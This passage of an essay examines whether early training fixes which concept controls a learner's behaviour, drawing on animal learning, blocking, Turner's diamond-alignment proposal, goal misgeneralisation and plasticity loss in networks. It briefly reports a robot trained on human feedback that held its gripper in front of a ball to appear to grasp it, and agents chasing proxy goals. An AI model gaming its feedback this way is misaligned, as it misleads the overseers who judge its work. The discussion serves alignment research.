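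An object's colour affected how well chicks' attachment to it lasted. The researchers used blue because chicks seem drawn to it without training, and green because it attracts them less. After one day with a green object, chicks spent 65% of their time near it on the first day of testing but only 52% two days later. With a blue object, the preference remained stable at 62%. After three days of exposure, the preference was stable for both colours, at 69%.

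The contrast was greater in chicks that spent a day with one object, two days with a second, and then chose between the first object and one they had never seen. Those that started with blue spent 83% of their time near it, while those that started with green spent 42% of their time near green, which was not reliably different from chance. Lemaire and colleagues conclude that inborn preferences pull chicks towards the more attractive object before their memories are fully consolidated. *The power of innate* reports a similar pattern, in which chicks' preference for an artificial box fell over 21 hours while their preference for a fowl remained stable. Other researchers have reported that imprinting on a live hen is irreversible.

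These results suggest that an early tendency can still influence which representation controls a behaviour after learning has begun, though its influence seems strongest when the learning is weak. Two chicks with equal preferences can also differ in how firmly they hold them. In an experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks trained for 15 minutes and chicks trained for an hour had similar preferences the next day. The difference appeared only after a session with an unfamiliar object, which weakened the original preference less in the chicks that had trained for longer.

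### From moving things to hands and gaze

The chicks show a representation taking over a behaviour, but they provide less evidence about how a crude early bias determines which concept forms. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) addresses that question more directly with a computer model of infant vision that learns to recognise hands and the direction of people's gaze from unlabelled videos.

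*Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (Harari, 2012) describes a model that starts with a detector for "mover" events, in which something moves into contact with a stationary thing and leaves it moved or changed. The detector has no concept of a hand. It divides each frame into small squares and looks for motion into a square, then motion out of it, then a lasting change in its appearance. In test videos it found 116 of the 128 occasions on which someone picked up an object or put one down. It also raised 124 false alarms, many of them for other parts of the person's body.

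This crude signal was much better than the alternatives Harari tried. With the help of tracking, 64.7% of its 2,500 best candidate patches were hands, compared with 16.8% for motion alone and under 1% for regions that stood out visually. The system then followed each candidate for up to two seconds to collect more views, and learned where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. It could now recognise an unfamiliar-looking hand from its position, and use that hand's appearance to learn new positions. At a constant 90% precision, the share of the area in which hands appeared that its detections covered rose from 22% to 81%. After a few rounds, the system performed almost as well as a detector trained on human labels.

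The system then used the same events to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so the direction from the face to a mover event is a reasonable guess at where the person was looking. On videos of people it hadn't trained on, the system came within 20 degrees of the right direction in 71% of images. Two adults who saw the same small pictures of faces managed 70% and 81%. For this stage the researchers gave the system a ready-made face detector, so it didn't learn everything from motion.

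*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, a review that draws on this work, argues that brains need such internal signals to learn about things that matter to the organism but don't stand out statistically. Hands are a good example because they are small and constantly change shape. The failure of the alternatives is limited evidence, since Harari could test only the methods of the time, and a large modern network might discover hands from ordinary prediction. Still, in this system the initial bias selected which concept formed, rather than just speeding up the learning of one that would have formed anyway.

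The model provides no evidence about motivation, because it receives no rewards and takes no actions, and so has no behaviour for the concept of a hand to inherit. Applying the result to early shaping requires assuming that a trained tendency, such as looking at people's hands while they handle things, could serve the same function as the mover detector. This is plausible, because such a tendency would fill a baby's experience with the same useful examples. Harari cites evidence that infants look longer at hands that are handling objects.

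Reaching and grabbing give a baby plenty of views of her own hands, but may teach her little about how other people's hands look. Harari also trained a detector on videos that two adults recorded from roughly their own eye position while moving their hands and handling objects. Its precision never exceeded 5% on other people handling objects. On other people's freely moving hands, it reached about 15% in a range where the mover-trained detector reached 97%.

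## Which of several concepts inherits the behaviour

The third premise is that early behaviour influences which concept connects to it. One behaviour usually fits many concepts. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for driving up to diamonds. The same driving also fits the concepts of gems, shiny things, small hard objects, and whatever the trainer calls a diamond. If all these concepts are equally active whenever the reward arrives, a policy gradient strengthens their links to the driving by the same amount, and the trainer can't tell from the robot's behaviour which concept controls it. According to the premise, the robot's history can determine which one does.

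### Two cues and one reward

In 1972, the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner published a simple rule for how cues share the credit for a reward. Each cue has a strength *V*, which is how much reward it leads the learner to expect. After every trial, each cue that was present changes by

ΔV = η × (R − ΣV)

where *R* is the reward, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and η is the step size. The term in brackets is the prediction error.

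Suppose cue A appears alone ten times, followed each time by a reward of 1, and the step size is 0.3. Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error, so A's strength is 0.3 after one trial, 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten. Then cue B starts to appear alongside A. Only 0.03 of the reward is still unexpected, and the two cues share it equally, so they settle at about 0.99 and 0.01. If they had appeared together from the start, each would have settled at 0.5. B accompanies the reward just as reliably in both cases, but it gains almost no influence in the first because A was there earlier, an effect psychologists call blocking.

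Policy gradients have a similar property. In the juice example, a rewarded turn strengthens each active link in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the baby's chance of turning. If an older cue already makes her turn 97% of the time, a new concept's link grows less than an eighth as fast as it would if she turned half the time. A baseline that has risen to match the expected reward slows it further. However, her chance of turning never quite reaches 100%, so the new link keeps growing, ever more slowly. This kind of blocking only delays the link, although the delay could easily outlast a training run.

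### Kamin's rats

The classic evidence for blocking comes from Kamin's *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967). He trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, then occasionally gave them a three-minute signal that ended in a half-second electric shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total for the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the rats ignored the signal, and 0 means they stopped pressing during it.

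One group had eight trials in which a noise and a light came on together before the shock. When the light later came on alone, these rats almost stopped pressing, with a ratio of 0.05. A second group had sixteen trials in which only the noise came before the shock, then the same eight trials with both. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, about the same as for rats that had never experienced the light before a shock (0.44). A third group had the same 24 trials as the second but in the opposite order, and their ratio was 0.25. They feared the light less than the first group did, which Kamin attributes to the four days between their last trial with the light and the test. That delay should have made the effect of order look smaller than it was.

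This comparison bears directly on the premise, since the same experiences in a different order left a different cue in control. The Rescorla-Wagner rule reproduces the pattern, with the noise as cue A and the light as cue B:

| Training | Strength of the light in the model | Rats' suppression ratio for the light (lower means more fear) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and light together | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, then both | 0.01 | 0.45 |
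| Both, then noise alone | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Noise alone, then both with a stronger shock | 0.51 | 0.14 |

For the last row, Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he added the light, represented in the model as a reward of 2 instead of 1. The rats learned to fear the light. When he used the strong shock throughout, the light stayed mostly blocked, at 0.36, so the change in the shock mattered more than its strength. Kamin concluded that animals learn when an outcome surprises them. Blocking was only partial if he stopped training with the noise early, and it disappeared if he extinguished the fear of the noise before adding the light.

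The blocked rats had noticed the light. Of 153 rats, 106 pressed relatively more the first time the light came on with the noise, and only 17 pressed less. A learner can therefore represent a cue, encounter it just before every reward or shock, and still not connect the cue to its behaviour.

### Fifteen failures to replicate

Blocking became a standard test for theories of learning, and researchers reported it in species from honeybees to humans. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues described fifteen experiments on mice and rats that failed to produce it reliably. They had expected to find it, since some of them had done so before. Their procedures closely followed published ones, and the last experiment copied one exactly. They suggest that journals' preference for positive results may have made blocking look more robust than it is.

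Soto (2017) replied that learning models developed since the Rescorla-Wagner model can explain the failures. He pointed out that ten of the experiments used two cues from the same sense, such as a tone and a clicker. An animal that fears the tone may also fear the clicker because the two sound alike, which would hide any blocking. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, added that in three others, including the exact replication, the control animals hardly feared the test cue, so there was nothing to block.

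Even if both criticisms are right, two experiments are unaffected. In one, both groups feared the test cue strongly, with no sign of blocking. In the other, the difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. The first criticism is also open to doubt because pigeons have shown blocking between two visual cues, as Seraganian acknowledges. *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, by the team that ran the fifteen experiments, defends the team's original claim that researchers don't understand the conditions under which blocking occurs.

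Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), one of whom also worked on the failed replications, call blocking "quite parameter dependent". *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* found blocking among 200 people who estimated which cues led to an allergy, but the effect size was only 0.15 standard deviations. Animals evidently can show blocking, but researchers can't count on it in a new setting. Artificial networks are easier to reason about because engineers know their learning rule, although they would still have to measure how strong the effect is in a large network.

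### When the old cue blocks the better concept

Blocking supports the idea that order matters, but it also suggests that early shaping could prevent the behaviour from connecting to the concept the trainer intended. Before a system has the concept of a diamond, reward can only strengthen responses to cruder features, such as a shiny patch in the camera image. If the shiny patch already accounts for the reward by the time the concept forms, "diamond" is in the position of cue B and ends up with a strength of 0.01.

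The intended concept can still become linked to the behaviour if the crude cue is unreliable, because each time the cue fails, it leaves some error that a better predictor can reduce. How well later data can separate the cues this way depends on whether later training overwrites early shaping.

A later concept can also become connected to an early behaviour by sharing features with the old cue. If pouch-shaped patches made a baby reach, a later concept that activates the same feature immediately inherits part of its influence on reaching. This favours the concept that most resembles the old trigger. For a robot that learned to approach shiny patches, that is probably "shiny thing". A trainer who wants "diamond" to inherit the behaviour would need an early trigger that overlaps more with diamonds than with glass, which is hard to arrange before the system can tell them apart.

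### Turner's diamond proposal

Turner's proposal for an AI that values diamonds avoids this problem by having the network learn the concept before the behaviour. Turner (TurnTrout online) uses diamonds so that he can think through an alignment method without settling what people value. The network first learns about the world, including diamonds, through self-supervised prediction. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. After these two stages, the trainer starts rewarding the robot for approaching diamonds it can see.

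At this point, a small change to the network could produce either "if there is a diamond, approach it" or "if there is a gem, approach it". Turner therefore adds contrast cases, in which the robot loses reward for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or a small or shiny white object that isn't a diamond. A link from "shiny" to approaching now brings penalties as well as rewards, while a link from "diamond" brings only rewards. He suggests examining which features a diamond activates inside the network, then adjusting the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. He also suggests putting a written label under the diamond to activate the concept more strongly, but the robot could then learn to approach the label instead.

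The robot then moves on to harder tasks, such as chess and real-world mazes, each ending with a diamond and a reward. Meanwhile, prediction keeps adding concepts, perhaps including "alien" abstractions that could have taken over from the diamond concept. Turner's claim about order is that the existing diamond link "gradient starves" these abstractions. Because that link already earns the reward, the learning rule does little to strengthen anything else. This is essentially blocking, with "diamond" as cue A and the alien abstraction as cue B.

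The proposal supports the third premise only by analogy, because the robot has the concept of a diamond before its first reward, so its behaviour isn't shaped before the concept exists. If the argument about gradients is right, it should apply to any link that earns the reward first, including one from a crude cue. But Turner's reason for expecting the first link to be a good one depends on the robot already having the concept. He also describes the proposal as a story with invented details, and his open questions include how to make sure that the robot forms the diamond concept and comes to value diamonds.

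Two of his footnotes come closer to the premise. One cites theoretical work suggesting that a network learns something faster when it resembles what the network has already learned. If that holds for rewarded behaviour, an early habit would make some later connections form faster than others, even if the habit came before the concepts. The other cites a study in which networks with different designs learned the examples in standard datasets in a similar order. If concepts also form in a regular order, a trainer could predict which ones will be available when the rewards begin. However, the researchers could build artificial datasets in which the pattern disappeared, so it seems to come partly from the data.

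### Glitter and proximity

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the problem of building a diamond maximiser originated, doubts that the diamond concept alone would inherit the behaviour. Unless the trainer is very careful, he expects the robot to pick up many subgoals that merely accompanied the reward, such as finding glittering things, finding stones cut in a particular style, or being close to a diamond. He also expects the harder tasks to reward goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory well. He also worries about what these goals become once the system reflects on them, though that question is more about values than about which concept connects first.

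Turner agrees that proxies are one of his main worries but thinks fairly simple measures could deal with them. He asks why the robot would care only about glitter, rather than about both glitter and diamonds. He expects it to acquire several values and is content with that as long as the one for diamonds is strong.

His contrast cases work well for separating diamonds from glitter, because a trainer can easily show the robot glittering things that aren't diamonds. But they don't separate "a diamond exists" from "I am near a diamond", because the robot earns its reward by approaching a diamond and so is always near one when the reward arrives. The contrast cases change the object but never reward the robot for a diamond's existence somewhere else, so more data of the same kind would not separate the two concepts either.

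A commenter on Turner's proposal says that arguably none of the training rewards the robot for causing more diamonds to exist, so it may never think of making any, and it could even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. Turner replies that the trainer could add diamond-making to the tasks. He also expects the robot to want to make diamonds even without such tasks, just as he likes the idea of building Dyson swarms (arrays of satellites that collect a star's energy) though nobody has rewarded him for building one. The analogy is weak because he has other values, acquired over a lifetime, that could make the idea attractive.

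The same commenter objects that a network can have the concept "diamond" without having "approach a diamond" or "produce a diamond". Those are compounds, and approaching also requires some concept of oneself, or at least of the body one controls. The commenter compares a network's concepts to words and the possible links to sentences, and expects training to favour short sentences. "Diamond" may be one word, but the trainer's intended goal is a longer sentence, so training is less likely to select it over the alternatives. Imitating people who walk towards diamonds may shorten "approach a diamond" considerably, but nothing in the proposal obviously does the same for "produce a diamond".

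### When the trainer makes mistakes

The commenter regards imperfect labels as the proposal's main flaw. Suppose the trainer sometimes mistakes a piece of glass for a diamond and rewards the robot for approaching it. The concept "what the trainer takes for a diamond" then predicts rewards better than "diamond" does, so the commenter expects it to end up controlling the robot's behaviour.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows roughly how much a few mistakes could matter. Suppose "diamond" has a strength of 0.99 and "looks like a diamond to the trainer" is blocked at 0.01. A real diamond activates both. A piece of glass that the trainer mistakes for a diamond activates only the second, so the reward is unexpected and the second link jumps to about 0.3. The two links together now predict too much reward for a real diamond, so the next few diamonds weaken both equally until they add up to 1 again.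 Each mistake therefore reduces the diamond link's strength by 15%. After ten mistakes, with plenty of real diamonds in between, the diamond link has fallen to 0.19 and the second has risen to 0.81.

Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 labelled approaches, so ten mistakes could be an error rate of only 1%. But their effect depends heavily on the step size. If it were 0.03 instead of 0.3, they would reduce the diamond link only to 0.85.

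Pope replies that people rarely come to value activity in their own reward circuits, and have to read neuroscience to learn that the circuits exist. He thinks networks also have difficulty inferring the hidden process behind their rewards, and are more likely to memorise a few exceptions. Turner adds that the labelling happens very early, when the robot has the concept of a diamond but has never encountered the labelling process. Both replies fit the policy-gradient rule, which can't strengthen a link from a missing or inactive concept.

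The commenter answers that the robot doesn't need to understand the trainer, because any simple pattern in the mistakes is enough. In one experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Pope partly accepts this and expects the robot to develop several links at once. He thinks it might prefer cut and polished diamonds to large slabs of raw diamond, because people picture diamonds as cut and polished.

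They still disagree about how the links would share control. The commenter expects the better predictor's advantage to grow exponentially, so that even a few mistakes by the other could give it most of the influence. Turner expects a fairly smooth relationship between the number of mistakes and the strength of the resulting value. In the example above, each mistake weakens the diamond link smoothly, but the link's strength approaches zero if the mistakes continue.

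The objection seems strongest for mistakes that follow a pattern the network already represents. A network trained on images will almost certainly represent "looks like a diamond", so mistaking glass for diamond is a real problem. Mistakes that depend on the trainer's mood or tiredness are much less likely to match anything the network represents early in training.

### Coins, corners and colours

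Small game-playing agents have attached their behaviour to the wrong one of several correlated goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this failure goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it stays competent in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

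An agent that isn't pursuing coins can still collect one that lies in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava, and observes that the agent kept moving right, past the coin. Without the baseline, the 59% score could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the agent was partly pursuing coins.

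When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The two-cue arithmetic suggests that if the agent already expects its reward at the end of the level, the exceptions produce most of the prediction error and so have an outsized effect on the links. A few consistent labelling mistakes are dangerous for the same reason.

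The result was less encouraging when Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

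They also tested a choice in which location favoured neither option. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both colour and shape had predicted the reward perfectly in training, so something about the network or its learning process favoured colour.

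Kamin's experiments on rats suggest one way this could happen. When he paired the light with a quieter noise from the first trial, the rats later feared the light (0.03) but barely reacted to the noise (0.42), even though rats could learn to fear that noise on its own. Psychologists call this overshadowing. Kamin proposed that the rats learned about the light faster, and that the light then kept them from learning about the noise. This is supported by his finding that overshadowing disappeared when the shock was strong enough for rats to learn about either signal within a few trials.

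If networks behave similarly, the order of learning can matter even when nobody arranges it. An agent might learn "go right" first because it is easier than "go to the coin", which would leave little error for the coin to reduce. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback, but their experiments don't establish that timing is the reason.

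Sometimes no single concept inherits the behaviour. In the CoinRun agents, the component that chose actions learned to move right, while the component that predicted reward learned to value a location. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. When the keys outnumbered the chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though they no longer needed them all.

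Turner considers videos of these agents weak to moderate evidence for shard theory. The videos show that a correct reward can leave the choice of concept open. But none of the CoinRun or maze experiments varied what an agent learned first, so they don't test whether early behaviour settles that choice. To test this, researchers could first reward one agent for running right in levels without coins and another for touching coins in open rooms. They would then train both on identical recordings of play in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, so that neither agent's habits could change what it saw. If the agents chose differently once the coin moved, the difference would have to come from the earlier training.

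## Whether later training overwrites early shaping

The fourth premise is that the connection between a concept and an early behaviour survives further learning. In the two-cue example, blocking left cue A with a strength of 0.99 and cue B with 0.01. Whether that difference lasts depends mainly on what the learner encounters next.

### When later data tell the cues apart

If A and B always appear together from now on, followed each time by a reward of 1, the Rescorla-Wagner rule changes both strengths by the same amount on every trial. This can correct their sum but leaves the difference between them unchanged, so A remains the stronger cue however long training continues. If their starting strengths were swapped, B would remain the stronger cue instead.

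If A also sometimes appears alone without reward, each of these trials removes 30% of A's strength. The next trial with both cues raises A and B equally, which makes up part of the shortfall. If the two kinds of trial alternate, A and B have strengths of 0.20 and 0.74 after ten rounds, and 0.05 and 0.94 after twenty. They approach 0 and 1 from any starting point, because only those strengths predict the outcomes of both kinds of trial correctly.

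In this model, early shaping persists only where later data don't distinguish between the cues. If a robot learned to approach shiny patches before it had the concept of a diamond, enough later encounters with glass that brought no reward would erase the effect of that early training. But those encounters can't distinguish "I am near a diamond" from "a diamond exists", so early training could permanently determine which one the robot responds to. Early shaping therefore saves time at best when later data can correct a bad connection, and when they can't, the trainer can't tell from the robot's behaviour in training which connection it produced.

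### Weight decay

Language-model training usually includes another force that acts on the gap between the cues. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at every step, whatever the data. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give the rule for AdamW, a widely used method of updating weights. After the usual update from the data, AdamW subtracts from each weight *θ* the amount

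γ × λ × θ

where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, for which 0.1 has become a kind of default.

At a learning rate of 0.0003, each step therefore removes 0.003% of every weight. If A and B always appear together, the rewards keep the sum of their strengths close to 1 but don't affect the gap between them, so nothing opposes the decay of that gap. After 10,000 steps, 74% of the gap remains. After 100,000 steps, about 5% remains, and the strengths are roughly 0.52 and 0.48.

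Weight decay erases the effect of early training by making the two cues equally strong, whichever is better. This happens because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than weights of 1 and 0. If cue A is "shiny" and cue B is "diamond", the robot still expects about half a reward from a shiny piece of glass. Decay is also slow, and a final stage of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would remove only 0.1% of the gap between the weights.

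These results assume that a single weight links each cue to the behaviour. In a deep network, a link runs through several layers, so its strength depends on the product of several weights. Suppose each link consists of two equal weights in a row. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a strong link changes faster than a weak one. If the cues always appear together, the ratio between their strengths stays the same, even if it is 99 to 1. Weight decay no longer evens them out, because it shrinks all the weights by the same percentage. AdamW would still bring the two together, because it rescales the steps so that strong and weak links change by similar amounts. Whether early shaping fades can therefore depend on the optimiser as well as the data.

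The advantage of strong links can also turn a small head start into a large one. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) built a four-layer network with two parallel pathways that received the same input. They blocked one pathway from learning for 150 epochs, or passes through the data. When the block came at the start, the other pathway learned every feature and kept them all after the block ended. When it began at epoch 400, the blocked pathway missed only the features that neither pathway had learned yet. From epoch 750, the block made almost no difference. The network's overall output was the same in every case, so its behaviour didn't show which pathway was responsible. In separate simulations, a block of the same length had a larger effect in deeper networks.

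Kleinman and colleagues also tested whether early training affects how a network generalises. Their networks had to fill in a 100-by-100 table from 2,000 visible entries. Some first trained on a table built from ten underlying patterns, then on one built from five. The longer they trained on the first table, the worse they did on the hidden entries of the second. A one-layer network showed no such effect, but only because it never learned anything about hidden entries. With 4,000 visible entries, the effect disappeared in deeper networks too. This fits the two-cue example, since early training affected the result only when the later data allowed more than one answer.

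### Shaping as a starting point

A formal result in reinforcement learning seems to support the view that later training overwrites early shaping. Engineers often use reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. These rewards can easily encourage the wrong behaviour. If a robot earns a point for every step towards a diamond and loses nothing for stepping away, it can score more by pacing back and forth than by reaching the diamond.

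Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The engineer gives every situation *s* a potential Φ(*s*), such as a higher number for being closer to the diamond. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is now the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Stepping away costs at least as much as stepping closer earned, so the robot gains nothing by going round in circles. Along any path, the potentials in between cancel out. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy without these rewards is still the best with them. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

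*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) showed that this kind of shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values. The proof concerns learners that keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. It compares two learners with the same experiences, one that receives the shaping rewards and one that doesn't but whose table starts with Φ(*s*) added to the value of every action in situation *s*.

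After each experience, a learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the current estimate. The shaped learner's extra reward adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to this error. The other learner's error changes by the same amount, because its next value is higher by Φ(*s′*) before discounting and its current estimate is higher by Φ(*s*). Both learners therefore make the same corrections throughout. They also choose actions the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, because Φ(*s*) raises the value of every action in a situation equally.

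The table learner supports the case for overwriting because, under standard conditions, it reaches the same final values from any starting point. As long as it keeps trying every action in every situation, it eventually corrects whatever its early rewards taught it. Once those rewards stop, they leave behind only different starting values, even if they didn't follow the formula for *F*.

The correction can take a very long time, however. Wiewiora notes that when the starting values are too low, a learner may take time exponential in the number of situations and actions to first reach its goal. In a predictable environment, starting values that are too high reduce this to polynomial time. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that even with an ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid, whether an agent could exploit the shaping depended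 on its initial Q-values.

The assumptions are also demanding. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) says that shaping and starting values have the same effect only under "unrealistically strict conditions", including an identical sequence of experiences. In practice, an agent that has learned to avoid a room may never discover that the room is worth entering. Another assumption, that values are stored in a table, fails for deep networks. In a table, the learner can correct one entry without changing the others, and can do so as easily late in training as at the start. A network stores everything in shared weights, and early training can change how well it learns later.

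### Agents that stop learning

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced an extreme case of early training that later training didn't overwrite. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged body run. After it had collected 100 data points, they updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after collecting almost a million new data points.

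Poor experience could explain this, since an agent that can't run gathers no experience of running. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues took the experience of a different agent, which performed badly because it updated its network nine times per step. They gave this experience to a freshly initialised copy, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The experience was therefore good enough, and the problem was what early training had done to the network.

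The remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random values while keeping the stored experience. On simulated control tasks, this raised the average over the middle half of results from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. Common ways of preventing overfitting, including a penalty on large weights, couldn't replace resetting. The problem didn't arise on every task. The ordinary agent consistently succeeded at controlling a simulated running cheetah, and resets brought no major benefit there.

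Nikishin and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, in which the network fits its earliest data too closely. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that later work has moved towards causes measurable inside the network, such as units that stop responding, weights that grow and features that become less varied. Researchers call the general problem loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new.

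This is strong evidence that early training can have lasting effects, but weaker evidence for the fourth premise. That premise requires a useful tendency to survive while the network keeps learning concepts and connecting them to that tendency. An agent that can barely learn would also have trouble forming those connections.

### Blurred images and shuffled labels

Image networks are a more informative case, because some kinds of early training have lasting effects on them and others don't. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) compares them with kittens, whose vision can be permanently impaired if one eye stays covered during an early stage of life that biologists call a critical period.

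Researchers trained networks to recognise objects in images of 32 by 32 pixels. They first showed the networks blurred versions, made by shrinking the images to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again, and then trained every network on the sharp images for 160 epochs. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the damage was still severe, with up to three times the normal error. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and had little or no effect when it began late in training.

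The network recovered quickly, however, from early training on upside-down images. It also recovered from training with shuffled labels, where every cat might be labelled "ship", for example. Images of pure noise did lasting harm, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about real images from noise, but learns from blur that images have no fine detail. When the blur lasted too long, the network came to rely on its upper layers, which respond to an image's overall shape. Its middle layers remained underdeveloped even after the images became sharp.

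The shuffled labels are the closest parallel to an early behaviour. A network that labels cats as ships has learned useful features but attached the wrong response to them, and later training easily corrected the response, whereas blur affected the features themselves. If this pattern carries over to rewarded behaviour, an early habit is most likely to last by changing which features the network learns. For example, a baby who watches hands gets better material for learning about hands. A habit that only attaches an action to features the network would have learned anyway should be easy to replace.

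The comparison is inexact because the later training contradicted the shuffled labels on every image, whereas a trainer who rewards an early behaviour usually keeps rewarding it. These networks also received no rewards and had no goals to choose between.

Increasing weight decay also made the critical period longer, while removing it made the period shorter and sharper. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because decay slows the network's convergence and limits how far the upper layers can change to compensate for the blur, which encourages the lower layers to learn new features.

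### A first language that disappears

If early training always became entrenched, a second language should be harder for a language model to learn after it has mastered a first. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models with fewer than 140 million parameters each. Some versions were trained on German or Finnish first and then English, with 600 million tokens (words or parts of words) of each language. Others were trained on both languages from the start.

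The late starters learned English at least as well. They also lost their first language rapidly once exposure to it stopped, and by the end had forgotten almost all of it. Extending the training on each language from 6 epochs to 48 didn't prevent the loss. People, by contrast, usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language entirely. But children can forget theirs. Constantinescu and colleagues cite Korean-born adoptees in France who no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

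The models kept their first language if it continued to appear alongside the second. A penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the first language also preserved much of it, but made the models learn the second language worse. The penalty thus reproduced both human effects, which suggests that a critical period requires something to reduce plasticity and doesn't follow from successful learning alone.

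The two-cue model also fails to account for this loss. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue that never appears keeps its strength. In a network, later training can overwrite an early behaviour without exercising or contradicting it, because other learning changes the weights the behaviour depends on. A trainer who wanted an early behaviour to last until the right concept formed would probably have to keep rewarding it, as the sugar circuit does in the juice story.

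The models' failure to entrench may depend on their size. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found entrenchment because their networks were extremely small, while modern models have spare capacity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) indicates that spare capacity delays the loss of plasticity. The researchers trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each full rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it improved, then discarded the copy.

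At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually, every model got worse at it. The decline began immediately after the first rotation in the smallest model, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. If *P* is the number of parameters, the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins is roughly

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

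so doubling the parameters delays it by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that a model with 1 billion parameters would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. These are extrapolations well beyond the models tested, and the measured changes were small. The largest model's best improvement over its first test was little more than 1.5%.

Three of the models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout, so abrupt changes of language weren't the only cause. Growing weights, inactive units and unusual attention patterns often accompanied the decline, but none fully explained it. Loss of plasticity also differs from persistence of early learning. It preserves whatever the network contains when it becomes hard to change, which could have been learned midway through training as easily as at the start.

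Developers may also want their models to stay easy to change. Han and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. More decay than the default of 0.1 generally made the models better at learning these tasks, sometimes even when it had made them worse at predicting text. On reasoning tasks, the best value they tried was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model trained on 140. In the two-cue example, a decay of 1.0 would reduce the gap to 5% in 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. A developer who raised weight decay to make a model easier to fine-tune could therefore weaken the traces of early shaping without intending to.

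### Overwritten or masked?

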